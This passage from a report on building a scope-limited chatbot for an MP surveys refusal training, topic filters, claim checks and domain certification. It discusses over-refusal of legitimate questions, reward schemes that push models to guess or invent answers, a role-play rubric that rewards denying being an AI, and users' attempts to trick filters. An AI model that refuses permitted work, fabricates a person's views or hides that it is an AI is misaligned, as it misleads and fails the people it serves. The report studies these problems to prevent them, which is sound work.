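In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues gave Mistral several permitted tasks at once. In the first version, it was allowed to do six language tasks, such as summarising, and its forbidden examples were mathematics problems and program execution. The second version swapped the two groups. In both versions, the new kinds of request were question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

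| Method | Language jobs: permitted requests refused | Language jobs: new kinds refused | Mathematics and programs: permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programs: new kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
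| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With each of the five methods that added training, the model refused at least 95% of the kinds of forbidden request it was trained on. The methods differed much more on new kinds. Fine-tuned models refused only 28% of those requests when trained on two kinds of forbidden request, and 52% when trained on six. The permitted jobs also changed, so the number of kinds may not be the only cause of the difference.

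A more controlled test kept the number of forbidden examples at 2,048 but drew them from a growing number of categories. Yunis and colleagues conclude from graphs of the results that Circuit Breakers do relatively better when the examples have little variety, and that fine-tuning is much stronger when they have more. This is their main practical finding, but in the table, Circuit Breakers refused far more new requests than fine-tuning did, even with six kinds of forbidden example. Fine-tuning did better mainly in tests with a single permitted job, whereas a politician's chatbot has several.

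Fine-tuning also made the model better at its permitted jobs. Its average score on the language jobs was 0.46, compared with 0.25 for both the prompt and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers are meant to preserve the model's existing behaviour on permitted requests, including its mistakes, so they wrongly refused as many of these requests as the prompt alone did. They were also hard to set up, because small changes in training length made large differences. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples are available.

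The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number, because most methods worked quite well with as few as 128. If Thorley's supplier trains a model to refuse hundreds of questions about food, it may still choose an entrance song for her. It also helps to include forbidden examples that closely resemble permitted ones. When Yunis and colleagues allowed a model to summarise only news, every method that involved training worked well if the forbidden examples included other kinds of summary.

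The comparison has clear limits for an office choosing a method today. The models are small and old, and none of the methods came close to stopping every deliberate attempt to get around the restrictions. The researchers detected refusals mostly by looking for words such as "cannot" near the start of a reply. They scored performance on the permitted tasks but had no reason to check for invented opinions.

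A successor, *Steering to Say No* (2026), compared steering with fine-tuning on 200 examples, using models that handle images as well as text. Steering produced more refusals of out-of-scope requests in 41 of 48 settings. Fine-tuning was erratic, with a refusal rate of 7.5% in one setting and 100% in another. This supports the warning about small training sets, but 200 examples may have been too few for a fair test of fine-tuning.

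### Practice at staying on topic

Real users often approach a forbidden subject gradually. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) presents training data for such cases, built from 1,080 machine-written conversations about everyday services such as health appointments and insurance. A language model wrote five diversions for each conversation and chose where to insert them. The target reply to every diversion was a fixed refusal.

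The training data covered some services but left out banking, which was used for testing. For a harder test, two experts wrote five diversions for each of 20 banking conversations.

| Model | Machine-written diversions declined | Human-written diversions declined | Legitimate messages answered in the human-written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt only | 74.0% | 52.5% | 99.7% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 99.1% |
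| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4's conversations | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

The training clearly carried over to a new service, but the nearly perfect scores on machine-written diversions were misleading because those diversions tended to change the subject abruptly, for example by asking a flight-booking chatbot to recommend a good book. People wrote subtler ones, more like asking about beaches near the destination. In Thorley's case, a constituent discussing housing repairs might ask her which estate she would least like to live on, which sounds on-topic but invites an invented answer.

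The version trained on Mixtral's conversations declined more of the human-written diversions than the other versions did, but about a fifth of the messages it refused were legitimate. One likely reason is that Mixtral often labelled on-topic messages as diversions, and the filter Sreedhar and colleagues used may have missed some of these errors. A politician's chatbot trained on such errors would learn to refuse questions it is meant to answer.

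The method could also teach a persona chatbot to invent answers. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot tells a customer that a flight is booked and gives the number 1234, though no booking exists. This is harmless in an exercise about staying on topic, but if Thorley's supplier had a language model write hundreds of on-topic conversations with her, they would contain many invented positions, and training would treat those as correct answers.

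### Teaching a character not to know

For *Character-LLM*, Shao and colleagues trained models on scenes from a character's life and on "protective experiences", scenes in which someone keeps asking about something the character can't know and the character is puzzled. They report that fewer than 100 protective scenes per character were enough for the model to respond the same way to new questions of this type.

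The paper illustrates this by asking two models playing Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python. The one trained without protective scenes answered, while the one trained with them said it didn't understand. The paper gives examples of the effect but not refusal rates with and without the scenes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The same model, trained to play Beethoven, also invented part of his life. When asked about his parents, it replied that his mother had supported him during his early years in Vienna by working there as a seamstress. In fact, she died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues cite this reply favourably because its memories and emotions make it sound more like a real person. The protective scenes had taught the model to be ignorant of modern technology, but not to recognise gaps in its information about Beethoven.

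R-tuning targets gaps in a model's knowledge more directly. It finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning and a related method that also puts documents into the training prompts. For a chatbot that plays a politician, the supplier should choose the target reply by checking whether the supplied passages answer the question, not whether the model guesses correctly.

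### Editing the tendency to refuse

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, studied refusals by role-playing models. Their benchmark has requests that conflict with the information supplied about a role, requests that conflict with knowledge the model gained in training, and requests with no conflict, which are needed to detect over-refusal. They then edited the models' internal representations to improve refusals.

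This kind of editing resembles the steering described earlier, except that it targets refusal instead of a character trait. It requires far less computing than retraining, but it works only if the shift affects the questions the model should refuse.

Two later studies suggest that this is difficult. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to danger. The two types shared an internal component, but each also had components of its own. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found separate activation directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between proper refusals and over-refusal, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

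If this applies to persona chatbots, a simple edit that stops Thorley's chatbot from inventing a view on Mill Road will also make it refuse more questions about the fare cap, much as a stricter prompt would. An edit that took effect only when the passages lacked an answer would avoid this, but it would need a reliable way to detect when an answer was missing.

### The marking scheme decides what the model learns

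A model trained with reinforcement learning learns to do whatever earns a high score, so the scoring rules matter as much as the examples. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents on unanswerable questions and had the search tool return a message that it could not supply an answer. Search-R1, whose training rewarded only exact correct answers and never "unknown", abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers 94% of the time. Three other models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, abstained 83.7% of the time on average.

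This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that current scoring rewards guessing, but the models differ in many ways besides their rewards. A newer model won't necessarily abstain, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are among the newest, also abstained only 3.2% of the time in this test.

Role-play adds scores for qualities other than accuracy. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, trained models on three rewards: basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style. The method works in steps:

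1. For each question, the training software collects 15 replies from the model and one from GPT-4o.
2. GPT-4o scores every reply against a written rubric for each reward.
3. The software finds which reward has risen furthest above its recent trend and gives it the most weight.
4. It sets aside replies that score well overall but conflict with progress on that reward.
5. It makes the better remaining replies more likely.

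The persona-knowledge rubric runs from 0 to 5. A reply scores 2 if it confidently answers a question about an attribute that the persona's description doesn't mention. Invented details therefore lose marks, which is unusual and welcome in a role-play rubric.

But the top score also requires the persona not to acknowledge being an AI, for the sake of "complete immersion". If Thorley's chatbot replied, "I'm an AI, and I don't have a statement from Anna on that," it could lose marks for admitting that it's an AI. A refusal in her voice, such as "I haven't taken a position on that," would score better but might be false. Under the rubric, the judge also uses a reference answer to decide whether the persona should refuse. If that answer contains made-up information, the training will reward the model for making things up.

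Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on each reward separately, which shows how much the choice of reward matters. All the scores below come from RoleMRC, a role-play test.

| Reward used in training | Answers or refuses according to the character's knowledge | Follows instructions over several turns | Follows higher-priority instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these (fine-tuned starting model) | 49% | 66% | 88% |
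| Basic dialogue | 53% | 77% | 88% |
| Persona knowledge | 71% | 58% | 72% |
| Style | 46% | 39% | 35% |
| All three, with MOA | 67% | 77% | 93% |

Training for persona knowledge made the model much better at choosing when to answer and when to refuse. Training for style alone made it slightly worse at this and much worse at following higher-priority instructions. That is a serious risk for a politician's chatbot, because its scope and abstention rules are instructions of this kind. Combining the rewards avoided most of the decline. GPT-4o also scored the test, and some training questions came from the same collection as the test, so the improvements may be smaller elsewhere.

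Combining rewards doesn't guarantee that accuracy wins. Suppose the chatbot writes two replies to the biscuit question, with these invented scores:

| Reply | Basic dialogue | Persona knowledge | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chocolate digestives, and I always dunk them!" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "I don't have a statement from Anna on that." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the two replies score the same, so training favours neither. If persona knowledge counts for half and each of the others for a quarter, the abstention scores 0.85 and the invented answer 0.70. If style counts for half, the invented answer wins by the same margin. MOA changes its weights during training, so it could favour the abstention at some times and the invented answer at others. For a real politician, a reply should earn a reward only if the file supports it, so that charm can't make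 up for a false statement.

Researchers' judgements can also favour invention. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, a model playing a 19-year-old farmer from New York who loves fitness warns a camper not to end up "like me, with a bunch of cramps and sore muscles". The character's description doesn't mention cramps, yet Liao and colleagues praise the trained model for richer personal detail. In *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 fill in characters' families and homes before training a model on them. The model scored 6.19 out of 7 for avoiding hallucination, compared with 5.70 for GPT-4. That score measures whether a character keeps to suitable knowledge and skills, so the made-up families didn't lower the score.

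### What training can damage

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) found that fine-tuning on role-play data significantly harmed its models' general abilities as agents. Fine-tuning also raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score for handling politically sensitive requests from about 82 to 98, which the report counts as better refusal of risky conversations. This could be a fault in a chatbot for an MP's office, since a model trained to avoid politics may refuse to explain how the MP voted.

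Restricting a model's scope through training doesn't always reduce its general ability. When Sreedhar and colleagues added their on-topic conversations to another model's training data, its score on a general conversation test rose slightly, from 7.26 to 7.42 out of 10. Liao and colleagues also report that their model kept its general abilities on four standard tests. An MP's chatbot can get worse at programming without harm, but it still has to understand a badly worded complaint about damp. The office should therefore test the trained model on real casework, with constituents' names removed.

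### A small training set for Anna Thorley

A supplier could start with about 400 examples. Each would include passages the search software might return, because the model has to learn to check them. The numbers below are untested suggestions.

| Kind of question | Examples | Request | Passage supplied | Target reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic, documented | 140 | "Do you support the £2 bus fare cap?" | Her speech on fares | "Yes. Anna supported the £2 cap in a speech." |
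| On-topic, undocumented | 140 | "Should Mill Road get a bus lane?" | Her speech on fares | "I don't have a statement from Anna on that. Shall I pass your question to her office?" |
| Off-topic, about the person | 60 | "What is your favourite biscuit?" | Her speech on fares | "I can only help with transport, housing and constituency business." |
| Off-topic task | 60 | "Write me a poem about the sea." | Her speech on fares | "I can only help with transport, housing and constituency business." |

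The reply about biscuits mentions only the scope, so it is true whatever the public record contains. The 60 personal questions should cover many subjects, such as pets, music, nicknames and dating profiles, with only a few examples of each. Some should sound on-topic, such as a request for her favourite bus route. The supplier should include some documented questions that are awkwardly worded and some on contentious subjects, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse any question that looks difficult.

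The most useful training examples are probably matched pairs that ask the same question about the same MP but supply different files. For example, one file contains the MP's statement on a bus lane, which the model should report. The other contains only a speech about fares, so the model should abstain. The model can get both right only by checking the passages. The supplier should write these pairs about made-up MPs, to avoid training the model on false statements about Thorley.

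Other examples should place the questions later in a conversation, after a mistake, or after the user has expressed a view. A few should ask questions with false premises, such as why Thorley changed her mind about Mill Road. The target reply to that question should say that the file has no statement from her on the subject.

For preference training, the supplier can pair each target reply with a plausible bad one. The model should learn to prefer abstaining over inventing a position, such as "I have long backed a bus lane on Mill Road". Some pairs should also teach it to prefer a documented answer, such as the one on the fare cap, over a needless abstention. Without pairs that penalize needless abstentions, the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

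The supplier should keep whole subjects out of training and use them for testing. If training covered biscuits, pets and music, the test can ask what vegetable Thorley would be. The supplier should also test the untrained model on the same questions, using the office's best prompt, because a current model may already do well enough without training.

Thorley's positions should stay in the persona file, where the office can update them, while training teaches the model how to use the file. The office can check whether the model has learned this by adding a test statement in favour of the Mill Road bus lane to the file in a private copy of the chatbot. If the chatbot still abstains when asked about the lane, it may have learned to avoid questions about Mill Road instead of checking the file.

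## Restricting scope with filters and fixed answers

Even a well-trained model will sometimes answer when it should abstain. Software around the model can catch some of these cases by controlling which messages reach the model and which replies reach the constituent. An input filter classifies each message before the model receives it. An output filter checks the finished reply, and a claim check compares every statement it makes about Anna Thorley with her persona file. In the strictest design, the model writes nothing, and the software picks from answers that her office approved in advance.

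### Filters in a government chatbot

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services from published government guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model first sorts each message by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question the guidance can answer, then picks a type of response from a predefined set. One filter blocks inappropriate messages before the model writes an answer, and another checks the answer afterwards.

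Most of these filters are language models. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes each one as a further call to a model, with a list of rules to apply. The output filter either passes the answer or returns the numbers of the rules the answer broke. Other checks are much simpler. The system's official record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, describes software that rejects any message containing text that matches the pattern of an email address, phone number or bank card.

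The team decided to add the output filter in 2024, after testers exposed problems that it didn't think better prompts could fix. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) compares a separate model call for each rule, a single call covering all the rules, and a specially trained model. The team chose the single call because it was faster and cheaper, although a long combined prompt is harder to inspect and more likely to fail. One current rule excludes political rhetoric. Thorley's office couldn't copy that rule, because a chatbot has to produce some political rhetoric to explain an MP's positions.

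An output filter also delays answers, because it has to check the whole answer before users see any of it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an average of 10.7 seconds per answer, partly because of slow models. Users liked seeing the first part of an answer early, but this would require redesigning some of the filters.

In two public pilots, people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions and made 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate reply. The Government Digital Service reports that the filters stopped all 508, but that count wouldn't include attempts that nobody noticed. The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions, and 90% of its answers are accurate. The other 12% of in-scope questions get no answer, sometimes because their wording is ambiguous, so the team has set up the chatbot to ask users what they mean.

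### A thousand messages

A topic filter can let an off-topic message through or block a legitimate one. Suppose Thorley's chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are off-topic. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest lets 5 off-topic messages through and blocks 27 legitimate questions, which are more than a fifth of the 122 messages it blocks.

When fewer messages are off-topic, a larger share of the messages the filter blocks are legitimate. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages are off-topic, the same filter catches 19 of them and blocks 29 legitimate questions. An office that tests its filter with equal numbers of legitimate and off-topic messages won't see this.

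These error rates are realistic. The model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on Mixtral's conversations came close to both rates in a test where 11% of the messages were human-written diversions. That model itself decided whether to answer, without a separate filter, but the same calculation applies.

The most detailed figures for a purpose-built topic filter come from Singapore's Government Technology Agency. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) used GPT-4o to write more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and user messages, with off-topic messages in half of the pairs. They trained small classifiers on a sample of these pairs to judge whether a message was relevant to its system prompt, then tested the classifiers on about 17,000 other pairs.

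They report recall, the share of off-topic messages that a filter catches, and precision, the share of blocked messages that really are off-topic. When the two kinds of message are equally common, these figures give the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks:

share wrongly blocked = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The table applies the results to Thorley's 1,000 messages.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Off-topic let through (of 100) | Legitimate blocked (of 900) |
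|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, reads prompt and message together | 99% | 99% | 1 | 9 |
| Trained classifier, reads them separately | 95% | 99% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% | 1 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse | 97% | 94% | 3 | 56 |
| Comparison with six sample messages | 63% | 94% | 37 | 36 |
| Similarity between prompt and message | 42% | 97% | 58 | 12 |

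The last two columns are approximate, and rounding alone could put the true value of the first 9 anywhere from about 4 to 14. Still, the trained classifiers did clearly better than a general model given the same job, and took only about 0.03 seconds per message. The similarity method, which is the easiest to set up, missed more than half of the off-topic messages.

Each classifier gives a probability that the message is off-topic, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking it. A lower threshold catches more off-topic messages but also blocks more legitimate ones. Government teams in Singapore have used the filters internally since September 2024, and Chua and colleagues report typical thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. Thorley's office might reasonably choose a higher one, because a tenant with no heating may give up after a refusal, while answering an off-topic request for a poem would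 be only a small embarrassment.

### Why real messages are harder

GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages, so the 99% is probably too optimistic. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three other collections with unrelated system prompts, the classifier that had scored 99% caught only 74–83% of them. The one that had scored 95% caught 86–99%, so the scores on generated messages did not predict which classifier would do better on these requests.

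Filters for harmful content, which look for danger rather than departures from a topic, can show the same weakness. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how reliably filters rank a risky conversation above a safe one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 both scored about 1 on machine-written conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. An office that relied on the machine-written test would have thought the two filters equally good.

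Sreedhar and colleagues looked at why human-written diversions are harder than machine-written ones. Two-thirds of the machine-written diversions broke the rule about permitted subjects, compared with a third of the human-written ones. The human-written diversions more often raised a specifically forbidden subject or broke rules about tone or the order of the conversation.

A filter that reads each message alone can also misjudge follow-up questions. "And what about Mill Road?" is on-topic after a question about bus lanes but could be off-topic after a request for restaurants. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, a classifier trained on data like that of Sreedhar and colleagues, therefore reads the operator's rules and the whole conversation before it labels the latest message. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* takes a written description of the scope and a confidence threshold, set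 at 0.7 in its example. Neither company's documentation gives an accuracy figure, so an office that adopts one of these filters has to measure its accuracy itself.

Some legitimate questions contain words that look off-topic. A tenant might write that her landlord, a councillor for another party, won't repair the boiler, and a rule against discussing other politicians could block the message. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a chatbot for university policies, calls this a dead-end refusal. When that chatbot rejects a question, it searches for related permitted material and offers reworded questions that the user can click. A similar feature could offer the tenant "How do I report a landlord who won't make repairs?" This would let Thorley's office answer some of its 27 blocked questions without loosening the filter.

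### Questions that a topic filter should pass

None of these improvements would stop Thorley's chatbot from inventing a position on the Mill Road bus lane, because a topic filter should allow questions about transport.

Suppose that 40% of the 900 on-topic messages ask something her file doesn't answer, and that the model invents a reply to 30% of those it receives. The filter passes 97% of the 900, or 873 messages. Her file doesn't answer about 349 of these, and the model invents replies to about 105. A perfect topic filter would pass all 900, and the number of invented replies would rise to 108. The 40% and 30% are made up, but with any such figures, a filter that passes more on-topic messages slightly increases the number of invented replies.

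Similarity checks on the reply don't solve it either. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a chatbot for railway engineers that checks both the question and the reply. It turns the question and the retrieved passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rejects the question if their average similarity is below 0.3. It then compares the reply with the same passages and rejects the reply if the average is below 0.5. The study presents the second check as helping to prevent hallucinations.

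That check can catch a reply that changes the subject, but an invented answer about a bus lane may pass as easily as the question did. Even "Anna opposes the £2 fare cap" would probably pass, because it is on the same subject as her speech in favour of the cap.

### Checking each statement about the person

A claim check for Thorley's chatbot could work like RoleFact, the method for film characters, but without the confidence check that lets unsupported claims through. It would ignore greetings, offers of help and general information. A second model would classify each statement about Thorley as supported by the file, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. The software would release the reply only if the file supports every such statement.

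Suppose that a resident asks about the bus lane and the model drafts three sentences.

| Statement in the draft | What the file contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I spoke in favour of the £2 fare cap." | The speech | Supported |
| "I have long backed a bus lane on Mill Road." | Nothing | Unsupported |
| "I sit in that traffic every Friday." | Nothing | Unsupported |

Deleting the two unsupported sentences would leave only a true statement about fares in reply to a question about a bus lane, and the resident might well take it as a yes. Whenever the software removes the part that answered the question, it should replace the whole draft with the office's standard abstention. Alternatively, it could keep the true sentence and say what is missing: "Anna has spoken about bus fares, but I don't have a statement from her on a Mill Road bus lane." GOV.UK Chat gives partial answers of this kind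 when the guidance covers only part of a question.

Requiring a source for each answer is a weaker version of the check. *Carolina Guide* sets a minimum number of citations for substantive answers and has a separate program correct minor violations and reject serious ones. A citation makes it easier for the user to discover a false claim. But the model can cite the fares speech after a sentence about bus lanes, so a person or program still has to compare the claim with its source.

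Off-the-shelf tools check for invented answers separately from off-topic ones. OpenAI, for example, lists one check for hallucinated content, which compares text with stored documents, and another for off-topic content. The off-topic check alone does not catch positions that a chatbot invents on permitted subjects.

A claim check also makes mistakes. If the search misses the relevant speech, the check will block a true statement. It may pass a false one if the second model infers that an MP who wants cheap fares must also want bus lanes, and this is more likely if the same model wrote the draft. In the example of 1,000 messages, a check that caught 90% of inventions would reduce them from 105 to about 10. If it also wrongly blocked 5% of the 524 documented answers, residents would not receive about 26 of them.

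The 90% and 5% are invented too. The office could measure the real rates by taking 200 accurate replies, adding one made-up statement to half of them, and counting how many of each kind the check blocks. The made-up statements should include feelings and habits as well as positions, because a sentence about sitting in traffic doesn't look like a political claim.

### Domain certification

All the filters described so far have been tested for accuracy but offer no guarantee, and a user who finds the right wording may get past them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes an output filter with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a main model, L, which can discuss anything, and a small guide model, G. G was trained only on text in the permitted domain, so it gives a very low probability to text about anything else.

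The main model writes a reply of N tokens. The software then compares the probabilities that the two models give to that reply, and accepts it if

log₂ [L(reply | question) ÷ G(reply)] ≤ k × N

The threshold k controls how strict the filter is. Multiplying it by N stops the filter from rejecting replies because they are long. If the filter rejects a reply, the main model tries again up to T times, and the chatbot abstains if none of the replies pass.

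For example, suppose the main model gives each token of a reply a probability of 0.1. If the guide model gives each token 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. If the guide model gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is about 3.3. With k set at 2, the software accepts the reply in the first case and rejects it in the second.

The guarantee follows from this rule. The software accepts a reply only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(k × N) times the guide model's, so the chance of producing that reply in one attempt can't be higher than that. With T attempts, the chance is at most T times as high:

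chance of a given reply ≤ 2^(k × N) × T × G(reply)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the question, because the guide model never receives it, so the limit stays the same however cleverly a user words a request. For the rejected reply above, with one attempt, the limit is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and in other domains. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, and the guide model was more than 40 times smaller. With k set to best separate medical from off-topic answers, the filter rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the medical ones. The test used prepared answers from existing datasets, which are easier to filter than live conversation.

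A strong guarantee requires a stricter threshold. To limit the chance of each off-topic answer in the test set to 1 in 100,000, the filter had to reject 15% of the medical answers. At that rate, it would block 135 of Thorley's 900 on-topic messages. The researchers also adapted a medical benchmark so that a question counted as correct only if the filter would accept the right answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% with the 1 in 100,000 guarantee and 47.7% with a guarantee of 1 in 10 billion.

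The guarantee limits only the chance of each particular off-topic reply. Because there are a vast number of possible off-topic replies, the chance of getting any one of them could be much higher, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't calculate this overall chance. They also set the limit using a finite collection of off-topic replies, which may not include the ones users will seek.

Ignoring the question protects the filter from manipulation, but it can also let through answers to off-topic questions. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to how often a tax report is due, so the filter may accept the same reply when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, because the guide model would assign a much lower probability to "You should shower once a year."

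The method is better suited to a chatbot that must never discuss bomb-making than to one that must never misquote an MP. A guide model trained on Thorley's speeches would assign a fairly high probability to a sentence in favour of a bus lane, because it sounds like her. The researchers warn that a small guide model may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it might accept both "I support the fare cap" and "I oppose the fare cap". Her office would also struggle to build a guide model, because her file has only a dozen speeches, while the medical guide model was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers.

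### Answers written in advance

In 2023 a chatbot promoting Francis Suarez, then mayor of Miami and a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, matched voters' questions to prepared video answers. The software only chooses which answer to play, so it can't invent details such as a favourite biscuit, and the campaign can check every clip before a voter sees it.

The remaining risk is the choice. A simple matcher scores each approved answer for its similarity to the question and shows the best one if the score is high enough. Suppose that Thorley's office has approved the answer "Anna supports the £2 cap on bus fares", and that the matcher gives these invented scores:

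| Question | Score for the fare cap answer | Threshold of 0.70 | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you support the £2 fare cap?" | 0.93 | Shown | Shown |
| "Is the two-quid bus thing any good?" | 0.72 | Shown | Blocked |
| "Should Mill Road get a bus lane?" | 0.76 | Shown, wrongly | Blocked |

No threshold gets all three right, because the question about the bus lane scores higher than the casually worded one about fares. A language model would probably match questions to answers better. The software could allow it to return only the number of an approved answer or "none", which would prevent it from writing its own answers, though it could still choose badly.

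The harm from a wrong match depends on how the office worded the answer. If the approved text were "Yes, I've always supported that", the chatbot would falsely tell the resident that Thorley backs the bus lane, even though the office had approved every word. The answer would be wrong for the same reason that "Once a year" is bad advice about showering. An answer that names its subject is much safer, because a resident who asks about the lane and reads that Anna supports the fare cap can see that the chatbot has answered the wrong question.

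The office can make wrong matches easier to spot by showing the question each answer was written for. When two answers score about the same, the chatbot can ask the user to choose between them. A menu, like the one on ConnieChan.ai, removes the matching problem for anyone who uses it, because the user picks the question.

Fixed answers remove most of what makes a chatbot useful. The chatbot can't explain the fare cap more simply to someone who didn't understand it, or combine two answers when a resident asks about fares and housing in one message. It can't respond to the details of a damp flat or change its tone for a widow. AI Mark had lost much of this flexibility by the end, when it responded only to key phrases. A searchable page of questions and answers might serve constituents just as well as such a limited chatbot, and it would be easier to check.

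An office can handle different subjects differently. Thorley's could use fixed text for her views and let the model write freely about how to report a broken boiler, where the facts come from the council and her opinion isn't needed. The claim check would then be much simpler, because it would block any statement about Thorley outside the approved answers. Someone in the office would still have to date the approved answers and withdraw them when she changes her mind, since the software will keep repeating an old position as long as it stays on the list.
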